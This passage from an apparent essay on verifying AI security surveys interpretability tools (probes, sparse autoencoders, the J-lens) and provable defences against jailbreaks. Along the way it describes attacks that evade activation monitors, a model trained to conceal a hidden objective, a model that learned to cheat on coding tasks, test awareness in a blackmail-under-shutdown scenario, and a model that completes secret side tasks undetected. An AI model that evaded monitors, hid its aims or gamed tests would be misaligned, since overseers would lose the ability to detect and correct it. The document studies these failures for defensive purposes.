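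The objection is strongest against formal proofs. Scaling laws and learning-rate transfer have changed how companies plan and tune large models, and both are the kind of theory Belkin asks for. But scaling laws predict average loss, and learning-rate transfer is a method for training, so they are examples of useful theory more than evidence that a theory of security is close.

Trial and error also worked for building capable models because developers could measure progress directly, which is harder to do for security. Developers who try a new design can measure its error on text the network hasn't seen and keep the design if the error falls. When they try a new defence, they measure how often the attacks they already have succeed, and Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading that can be. Theory's poor record in building capable models is therefore weak evidence about whether security needs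 a theory, though it is a good reason not to expect one soon.

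## What inspecting a model's internals adds to a security claim

Even without a theory of training, a developer can examine the finished network with several tools that researchers have built. What a tool adds to a security claim depends on what it measures and how people check it.

### Probes

A researcher using a probe decides in advance what to look for. Suppose the company behind the email assistant wants to know whether the model's internal activity differs when an email contains a hidden instruction. It collects 1,000 emails with hidden instructions and 1,000 without, runs the model on each, and records one layer's activations at the last word. Each email now has a row of several thousand numbers, *h*, and a label for its group.

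The company then fits a weight for each of these numbers and a constant *b*, so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for emails with hidden instructions and low for the rest. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. If the layer had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the fitted weights were 1.5 and −1 with a constant of −1, the score would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, or a probability of 73%. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. Running it takes almost no compute, which made it practical for Anthropic to use one as the first screen in its latest classifiers.

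A probe learns whatever separates the two groups. If the emails with hidden instructions happen to be longer, the company may have built a length detector. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that probes detect correlations and need carefully chosen data.

A probe that finds nothing doesn't show that the information is missing. Suppose two activations have the same sign when a statement is true and opposite signs when it is false. No weighted sum of the two can separate the cases, so a linear probe would fail even though later layers could easily use the information.

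### Sparse autoencoders

Probes are little help with a problem nobody has thought of, because nobody will have collected labelled examples of it. One alternative is to identify what each neuron responds to. Sharkey and colleagues explain that this works poorly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A network can store more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are active at once. For example, two neurons can store three features as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. When the first feature is active with strength 1, it reads as 1 and the others read as −0.5, which the network can ignore by treating negative readings as zero. The features are distinct, but each neuron helps represent at least two of them. If two features are active together, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works best when that is rare.

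A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers, *f* = max(0, *Eh* + *c*), and approximately rebuilds the activations from that list as *h*′ = *Df* + *d*. In the basic version, training adjusts *E*, *D*, *c* and *d* to make |*h* − *h*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …) as small as possible. The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is a penalty on the size of the numbers in *f*, weighted by λ, which makes most of them zero for any given word.

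For each word of a text, the trained autoencoder produces a short list of active features with their strengths, and a remainder *h* − *h*′ that it failed to rebuild. The features have no names, so a person or another language model has to read the passages where a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o with this kind of tool.

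### Testing whether a feature matters

Probes and autoencoders find correlations. To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers change it and let the rest of the network run. If the unit vector *v* is the feature's direction, they can replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*v* to strengthen the feature, or with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* to remove it. They also need to compare the result with the effect of an equally large change in another direction, because any large enough change will alter the output.

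*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a tool for inspecting a model's internals called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the model's tendency to output each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get one direction per word at each layer. For a new activation, the lens produces a ranked list of the words that activation tends to make the model output.

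Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list, and the model said "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction and changed nothing else, the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

As a control, they split the model's full internal pattern for a concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a part containing everything else. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time. Swapping the rest, with a change of the same size, worked 5% of the time. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but a direction that controls what the model says it was thinking of might not control whether it forwards somebody's mail.

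### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) describes a hope called enumerative safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could check that none represents, for example, deliberate deception. They could then make a claim about everything the model might do, including on untried inputs. A security claim has the same scope, so this would support one much better than passing tests does.

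The argument works only if the list of features is complete, the labels are right on every input, and the harm depends on a feature that somebody would recognise as dangerous. The last condition could fail, because a model could help someone make a poison using only its features for chemistry, clear instructions and politeness.

The most obvious obstacle has been that researchers can't find all of a model's features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Even a set of features that large could also miss a rare harmful behaviour. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much the features leave out. When they replaced some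 of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Even if an autoencoder leaves little variance unexplained, that isn't very reassuring, because the unexplained part may include what matters. Gurnee and colleagues found that 6% to 7% of a concept's variance produced most of the effect in their experiment.

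The sparsity penalty can also make a label wrong. Suppose one feature stands for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active whenever "short" appears, but that increases the penalty. The autoencoder can reduce it by building "starts with S" into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in practice and called it absorption. Someone who tests the general feature on a few hundred words could reasonably label it "starts with S" and be wrong about "short". A feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, and nobody could find them by checking a dictionary, as they could for spelling.

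### How much to expect

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in 2023 that behavioural tests can measure a model's capabilities but will eventually fail to measure its aims. If testers suspect that a model is hiding a skill, they can train it on that skill, which penalises poor answers whether or not they are deliberate. But a model that only pretends to have good aims gives the same good answers as one that has them, so training doesn't separate the two. He proposed evaluating developers on whether they understand what kind of model their training produced and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

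Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how to prove such understanding. He also pointed out that a score for understanding, averaged over a narrow set of inputs, would not help an evaluator deal with rare failures. This is a serious problem for his proposal because most methods of scoring an explanation average over some set of inputs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of models, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared the tool he wanted to a brain scan.

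Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott replied to this kind of hope a month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, which people don't usually explain from their smallest parts up. A description short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly everything in a model file of perhaps a terabyte. They also think years of work have produced little of practical use. They prefer to look for large patterns of activity that correlate with properties such as honesty, and to read or change those patterns directly.

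Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and helped reverse-engineer the clock arithmetic network. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the same month, he doubts that any current approach, whether it examines a model's internals or its behaviour, can be highly reliable for very capable systems. A search through a model's internals can miss things, and researchers have no good way to know how much they missed. He still wants interpretability tools, because they might catch a model that evades behavioural tests.

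Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the plan of explaining a whole network from its parts, but not to looking inside a model. Their preferred method resembles a probe combined with an intervention. Nanda doesn't expect the bottom-up plan to deliver certainty either, and neither position gives much support to enumerative safety. Nanda disagrees with them more about how much research money the bottom-up work deserves, which matters less for judging a security claim made today.

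### Simple probes against autoencoders

Some of the pessimism came from an experiment by Nanda's own team. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat model. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and tested them on others, including jailbreaks that looked different from the training examples.

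An ordinary probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using the single best autoencoder feature didn't fit even the training examples well. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the rebuilt activations *h*′ also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on *h*, so the autoencoder had apparently lost some of the relevant information.

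The task suited probes because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Autoencoders are supposed to help most when nobody knows what to look for, which this comparison didn't test. But the comparison weakens the idea that a list of features contains everything important, since a safety team would want a feature like "the user wants to do harm" on the list.

DeepMind's team reduced its work on autoencoders after this. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it announced a broader shift from trying to reverse engineer networks to working directly on safety problems. Under the new programme, researchers choose a task where they can measure success and try the simplest method first, whether or not it involves the model's internals. This moves DeepMind's interpretability work closer to the ordinary experimental methods that interpretability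 once seemed likely to replace.

A monitor that scores very well on unfamiliar jailbreaks has still been tested only on a fixed set of attacks. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues designed attacks to evade the monitor and jailbreak the model at the same time. These attacks cut the share of harmful requests that one probe detected from 100% to 0%, while the jailbreak still worked about 90% of the time. However, the attackers could use the network's gradients, which an outsider without the weights can't do. Evading the monitor also made the model worse at a harder task, writing database queries. A probe may therefore make an attack considerably harder, but like any other filter, it needs to be tested against attacks designed to evade it.

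### An auditing game

Anthropic ran a test in which the people searching for a model's hidden objective didn't know what it was. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model that the systems scoring its answers during training have certain biases, and trained it to give answers that fit those biases. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring systems rate such recipes higher. It also tended to conceal the objective when asked about it.

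Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, and did not find the objective.

The experiment was small, with only one team in the restricted group. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The three successful teams also had both the internals and the training data, so we can't tell how much the internals contributed. Searching a training set for documents about biased scoring systems requires no knowledge of neurons. The game does show that people with deep access can find a flaw they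 haven't been told about, which is a good argument for giving auditors that access. But the teams knew they were playing an auditing game, and an auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop looking.

### Words that a model doesn't say

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the chocolate-loving model. On many kinds of prompts, even "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of the answer. They never appeared there in a comparison model without the hidden objective. A simpler lens, which reads each layer as if it were the last, showed neither word. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them among others such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

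They also examined four stages of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were frequent in the three later stages and almost absent in the first. The second stage came after the model had read invented documents about cheating but before the training in which it learned to cheat. Finding these words that early could be a useful warning. It could also mean that the lens partly detects what a model has read recently, in which case it would give false alarms about a model that had only read about fraud.

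The most informative experiment used a test in which an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. By the rule of three, that would put its failure rate on such prompts below about 1.7%. But the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

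The original 180 clean runs were partly evidence about how the model behaves when it treats a scenario as artificial. A developer could not have learned this by counting the clean runs, and it changes what they can reasonably conclude from them. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still refused because blackmail is wrong. I would also be more careful about the name "evaluation awareness", because some of the 28 words are also active outside tests. In another of the paper's cases, "fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read false search results that an auditor had planted, and the model then left them out of its answer. Removing "fake" might make a model less suspicious in general, as well as less aware of tests.

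That case is also encouraging for the email assistant, because the list included "injection", "fraud" and "poison". A company could try using such words as an alarm for prompt injections. It would first have to measure how often they appear when nothing is wrong, which takes more than one transcript.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction from their account. If a model silently reasons using things it might say, then training it to talk about honesty when interrupted should make it more honest when nobody interrupts. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on such interruptions, then tested it on reports about work in which an agent had invented a software bug. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.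 On a second test, the same procedure reversed only part of the improvement. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the account than readings that seem to make sense afterwards.

Outsiders can try the method on other models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This is helpful, but it doesn't yet test the safety results independently.

### Internals in system cards

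In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic described autoencoder features and related methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The company used them to look into particular questions, a much smaller role than that of Amodei's brain scan.

Anthropic used the tools more widely for Claude Mythos Preview later that spring. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that model's card, Anthropic's researchers trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and found features that they labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from training and monitored them using features for deception, cheating and awareness of tests. This is a sensible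 use of the features, because nobody can read all the transcripts from a large training run, and even a roughly accurate feature can help people choose which to read.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places its analysis of internals in a chapter on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Models' behaviour therefore changed the overall judgement, and the findings of the internal analysis weren't enough to keep the estimate at "very low".

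The card also gives a reason to want better tools for inspecting a model's internals. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If developers can rely less on the written reasoning, they will need more evidence from other sources.

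### Can inspection show that something is absent?

Inspecting a model's internals can refute a security claim only indirectly. If a probe flags some emails, the company still has to find one that makes the assistant leak, but it knows where to look. Inspection can also strengthen a claim. For example, testers can use it to check that a clean result wasn't due to the model treating the test as artificial, which gives better evidence than only counting how many tests the model passed.

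It is much harder to get from "we found no sign of it" to "it isn't there". A monitor that misses bad cases weakens the bound from the rule of three, just as a judge that misses leaks does. If the monitor catches a share *d* of bad cases, *n* trials without an alarm only put their rate below about 3/(*dn*). With 300,000 such trials, the bound is about one in 90,000 if the monitor catches 90% of bad cases, but one in 1,000 if it catches only 1%. If the monitor can't detect the problem at all, no number of trials gives a bound.

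There is good evidence that the J-lens misses some of what guides a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different instructions. When the model was asked to continue the passage, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When it was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared. The model used the information both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to name it. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude also still speaks fluently and recalls simple facts when researchers block the directions the lens reads. A harmful habit that a model had practised often enough might run in the same automatic way. Gurnee and colleagues say that they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

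None of these results supports a claim that a large model lacks a harmful tendency. Nanda and colleagues' account of the clock arithmetic network comes closest, but that network is small enough to test on every possible input instead.

Inspecting a model's internals also requires experiments. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Researchers often do this testing by trying their tools on a model with a known flaw, much as Kaur suggests for attacks, and an estimate of *d* would have to come from such trials too. But a planted objective may be unusually easy to see, because researchers instill it with thousands of documents on one subject. They can also test their tools on flaws that arose naturally, but only on those that somebody has already found another way.

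An explanation would have to do more than pass tests of this kind to support a claim about every input. Some researchers have started to turn explanations of very small networks into mathematical proofs, which don't depend on a sample of inputs.

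## What can be proved about a network

The proofs that cover the largest networks use no explanation of how the network works. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a guarantee for image classifiers of any design or size. At the time, methods that checked a network's calculations exactly had worked only on networks up to moderate size.

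### A vote under noise

Randomized smoothing wraps a procedure around an existing classifier. To label a picture, the defender makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If *p*A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*B the probability that it gets the runner-up, then no change to the picture smaller than *R* can alter the result, where

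*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

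When an attacker shifts the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the old and new clouds overlap a lot if the shift is small compared with σ. The defender knows only that the classifier gets 90% of the original cloud right. In the worst case, the wrong 10% all lies on the side the attacker is moving towards. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst classifier has a flat boundary, here 1.28 standard deviations from the original picture. If the attacker moves the picture 0.4 towards the boundary, which is 0.8 standard deviations, the correct label still gets 68% of the vote. At 0.64 it gets 50%, and the guarantee ends. Every other classifier that gets 90% of the original cloud right does at least as well.

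This proof covers every attack of a stated size, and it relies on a theory of the noise rather than an understanding of the network. It also avoids the main weakness of passed tests, that attackers choose their inputs. The defender adds the noise after the attacker has chosen, so the noisy copies are a random sample and the rule of three applies to them. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, then with 95% confidence the other labels have a share below 0.003%, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 2.0. A radius of 3.0 would require a share below one in a billion, and therefore about three billion copies.

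Adding more noise makes larger radii easier to guarantee, but the classifier then makes more mistakes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures, using a smoothed classifier that correctly labeled about 67% of unaltered ones. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

These radii are also small. An attacker with a budget of 0.64 could change one pixel value by 163 steps out of 255, or a thousand values by about five steps each. Nobody would notice if every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture changed by one step, but that change takes a budget of about 1.5.

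### From pictures to text

There is no obvious way to add a little normally distributed noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) makes this point and uses random deletion instead. Most certificates for text involve deleting, masking or replacing parts of it.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes the simplest method, erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The defender runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with the last token erased, then the last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the defender will catch the attack, whatever the gibberish was.

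The method requires extra filtering and raises more false alarms. Twenty extra checks per prompt may be practical, but if the attacker can insert three tokens anywhere, a 100-token prompt has 166,750 shortened versions to check. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would flag about 19% of harmless prompts after 21 checks, if its mistakes were independent. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* names running time as the method's main limitation and confirms that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the defender erases more tokens.

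A defence called SmoothLLM changes random characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the replies. Its certificate holds only if a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this is rarely true, because in tests on two kinds of attack the success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. It assumes only that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, and derives its bound from measurements of attacks. The new guarantee describes the measured attacks more accurately, but it depends partly on how past attacks behaved. An attacker who knows the defence would look for a jailbreak that still works with typing errors, such as a plainly worded story.

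*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about attacks. It certifies a safety detector, a language model instructed to say whether a prompt is harmful. One version masks each token of the prompt with probability β and measures how often the detector calls the masked copies harmful. If an attacker has changed *d* tokens, all of them are masked in a share β^*d* of the copies, and those copies are identical to masked copies of the original prompt. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, that is one copy in 100. If the detector flags 99.9% of masked copies of the original, it must therefore flag at least 0.9% of the copies of the altered prompt.

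The detector has to raise the alarm at a very low count for this to be useful. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. At that threshold, even a perfect detector with β = 0.1 can be certified for at most four changed tokens, since 0.1⁴ is above the threshold and 0.1⁵ is below it. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero in the cases they examined. They chose the low threshold by trying harmless prompts, and they say the results aren't an independent estimate of its false alarm rate.

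Their best result for a detector built on GPT-4o was a guarantee covering an average of 2.02 replaced tokens, using a million noisy copies per prompt and random replacement instead of masking. In a second setting, they left the first ten tokens of the prompt alone and added noise to everything after them, including some padding. There, a detector built on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, had a guarantee covering an average of 6.41 replaced tokens in the noisy part. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who inserts or deletes tokens.

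On these prompts, an average much larger than two tokens would be a mistake, even though two sounds low. Chen and colleagues went through the 50 harmful requests by hand and estimated that changing about three tokens is usually enough to remove the harmful meaning. If somebody asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, replacing "neighbour's" with "practice" makes the request innocent, but a detector with a guarantee against one-word changes still has to flag it. The same person could also ask how their late grandmother used to get into the flat next door without a key. The answer would be the same, but this question is far outside any radius because it shares hardly any words with the first.

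Distance in words is therefore a bad measure of harm in both directions. With images, a very small change to the pixels leaves the content the same. The problem is most obvious when β is 1 in the second setting. The detector then sees none of the text after the tenth token, so no change there can affect it, and the certified radius is infinite. Chen and colleagues point out that this can be misleading, because a short addition may change what the prompt means. The same caution applies to larger radii in general and to titles that promise a guarantee, such as *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). That method works with any model, including closed ones, and comes with a general analysis of smoothing defences, but a buyer still needs to know which prompts the guarantee covers.

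### A bound for every prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) drop the idea of distance and put the limit on the reply. They want a medical chatbot, for example, to stay on medicine whatever the user types. Their method, VALID, uses a second, much smaller language model, the guide, trained only on medical text. The large model generates a reply *y* to the prompt *x*. The guide is not given the prompt, and calculates how probable *y* is as medical text. The system sends the reply only if the large model's probability for it is at most 2^(*kN*) times the guide's, where *N* is the reply's length in tokens and *k* sets the strictness. After *T* rejected replies, the system declines to answer.

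The proof starts from the rule that the system can send *y* only if the large model's probability for *y* is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), where *G*(*y*) is the guide's probability. The chance of sending *y* on any one try is therefore also at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), and over *T* tries it is at most *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt. Suppose a reply about tax fraud has 20 tokens, and the guide gives each a probability of about one in a thousand, or 2⁻¹⁰. With *k* = 5 and one try, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

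This is the only certificate here that covers every possible prompt to a working language model, but it makes the model somewhat less useful. The underlying model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The certified system scored 66.7% when the probability of each off-topic reply in a test collection was bounded at 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% when the bound was 10⁻¹⁰.

The bound holds for every prompt, but only for one exact reply, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. If each of 20 words in a forbidden answer has three interchangeable versions, the answer has about 3.5 billion forms, and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of each only limits their total probability to 35%. Emde and colleagues explain that adding up the bounds over all forbidden replies is impractical because nobody can list them, so they check the limit only on a finite sample.

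The guide also checks only whether text is on topic, not whether it is true or safe. The guide for a tax chatbot would accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often one should shower, because it is a good answer to a question about tax returns. The guide may not distinguish two sentences with opposite meanings, and from a medical chatbot one could give the right dose and the other a wrong one. Emde and colleagues say the method is more likely to shush a model than to align it. The method would do little for the email assistant, since a message that forwards somebody's private mail looks like any other email.

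*BEAVER* (2025) works through a model's possible replies to bound the total probability that a reply breaks a rule. At the start, the probability of obeying the rule could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a reply with a probability of 60% obeys the rule, the lower limit rises to 60%, and if another with a probability of 25% breaks it, the upper limit falls to 75%. The verifier always examines the most probable unexplored branch next, and *BEAVER* proves that this is the best order. Both limits are certain at every step, unlike an estimate from a sample. But they apply to only one prompt, so the calculation has to be repeated for each new prompt an attacker writes.

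### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof that covers many inputs without checking each one needs a reason why the network gets them all right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that reason by reverse engineering the networks they studied in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right about 99.92% of the time, which anyone could confirm by trying all 16.8 million possible lists.

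They then worked out how the networks do it. Each has a single attention layer, which weights each number in the list and copies the numbers forward in proportion to their weights. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. If the list contains 10 and 13, the 13 gets about 40 times the weight of the 10, and the network will easily output 13. Lists are harder when the largest number is close to the others. In a list of one 13 and three 12s, the 13 gets only 53% of the weight.

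This explanation allows shorter proofs. One of them uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It also uses the fact that if the network correctly handles certain simplified lists, each with at most three different numbers, it also handles mixtures of them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. A proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so each simplification lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee.

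| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but allowing some worst cases that can't occur together | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally used more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate explanation tended to give stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations, because a false or vague explanation gives a weak guarantee. This improves on naming a feature after reading a few passages where it is active.

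Even in this tiny case, though, the proofs are weak evidence about the network. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, and an attacker would try those first. Someone who only wanted to know the average accuracy could test 3,000 random lists and get a much tighter bound with 95% confidence.

The method also gets harder to apply as networks grow. Their calculations contain small, noise-like irregularities that mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of a one-layer network's calculation separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. If each of 50 layers could double the error from the layer before, a proof would have to allow for a factor of about 10¹⁵. Gross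 and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, in which case there would be no short proof either.

### Estimates instead of proofs

One response is to assume that the unexplained parts of a network are unrelated unless there is a known reason why they aren't, instead of assuming the worst about them. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, looks for estimates based on this assumption. Such an estimate can be wrong, but it might still be useful where sampling is uninformative, as with failures too rare to show up in any practical test.

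Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and gave them random text of eight kinds, such as computer code or Spanish words. They picked tokens whose true frequency was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they knew from running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence.

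Some of the methods search for inputs that trigger the rare output. Suppose one in a billion random texts triggers it, but a search finds a narrower collection of texts in which one in 100 does. If the triggering texts are ten million times as common in the narrower collection as among the random texts, each counts as one ten-millionth of a text, and the estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁷, or one in a billion. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

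Another method works without finding a trigger. It records the activations just before the output for all 65,536 runs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes that the parts are also independent, so it can combine any first part with any second part, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, imaginary runs. It then counts how many of those would produce the token.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and the searches did better overall. Wu and Hilton still thought the second method more promising for safety, because a search can only estimate the probability of a failure that it can find. It therefore offers little beyond what adversarial training already does, and it would miss a trigger like a secret password. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reported that for the rarest outputs the searches often found no trigger and returned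 zero, while the second method tended to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts of a model's activity need not be independent. The paper proposes dividing the rare event into stages instead. If each of nine stages has a one in ten chance of following from the last, the event's one in a billion probability can be estimated without observing the whole event.

A low estimated failure rate on random text supports only a limited claim about attackers. If an attacker is at most a thousand times as likely as the random source to produce any given text, the failure is at most a thousand times as likely. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker who can write anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so if only one of them works, an estimator would have to distinguish a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹⁴ on random suffixes from zero.

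The Alignment Research Center has since chosen a more modest target, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at predicting a network's outputs. In May 2026 it reported a success with multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, whose weights were set at random. The usual way to find such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) instead starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes the distribution's average, spread and finer details of shape. According to the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, this method produces an estimate without running the network, and for wide networks the estimate is more accurate than sampling.

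The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a calculation of this kind can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour, provided it has a record of how training arrived at the weights. If so, someone could predict how often one chess program would beat another by reasoning about their strategies, without playing any games. The paper calls this conjecture bold, and the evidence for it comes mostly from untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that handling trained networks is "clearly essential" for practical use. The center has also published a set of trained networks for people to practise on, which are tiny compared with commercial language models and their many billions of weights. *AlgZoo* says that just doing as well as sampling on most of the larger networks in the set, including one with 432 weights, would be a major research breakthrough.

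*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the Alignment Research Center eventually hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to be very robust, because training could lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by changing it in ways that make the estimate too low, and the second may be easier. A proof wouldn't have this problem, because a false statement has no valid proof, however the model is trained.

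### Guaranteed safe AI

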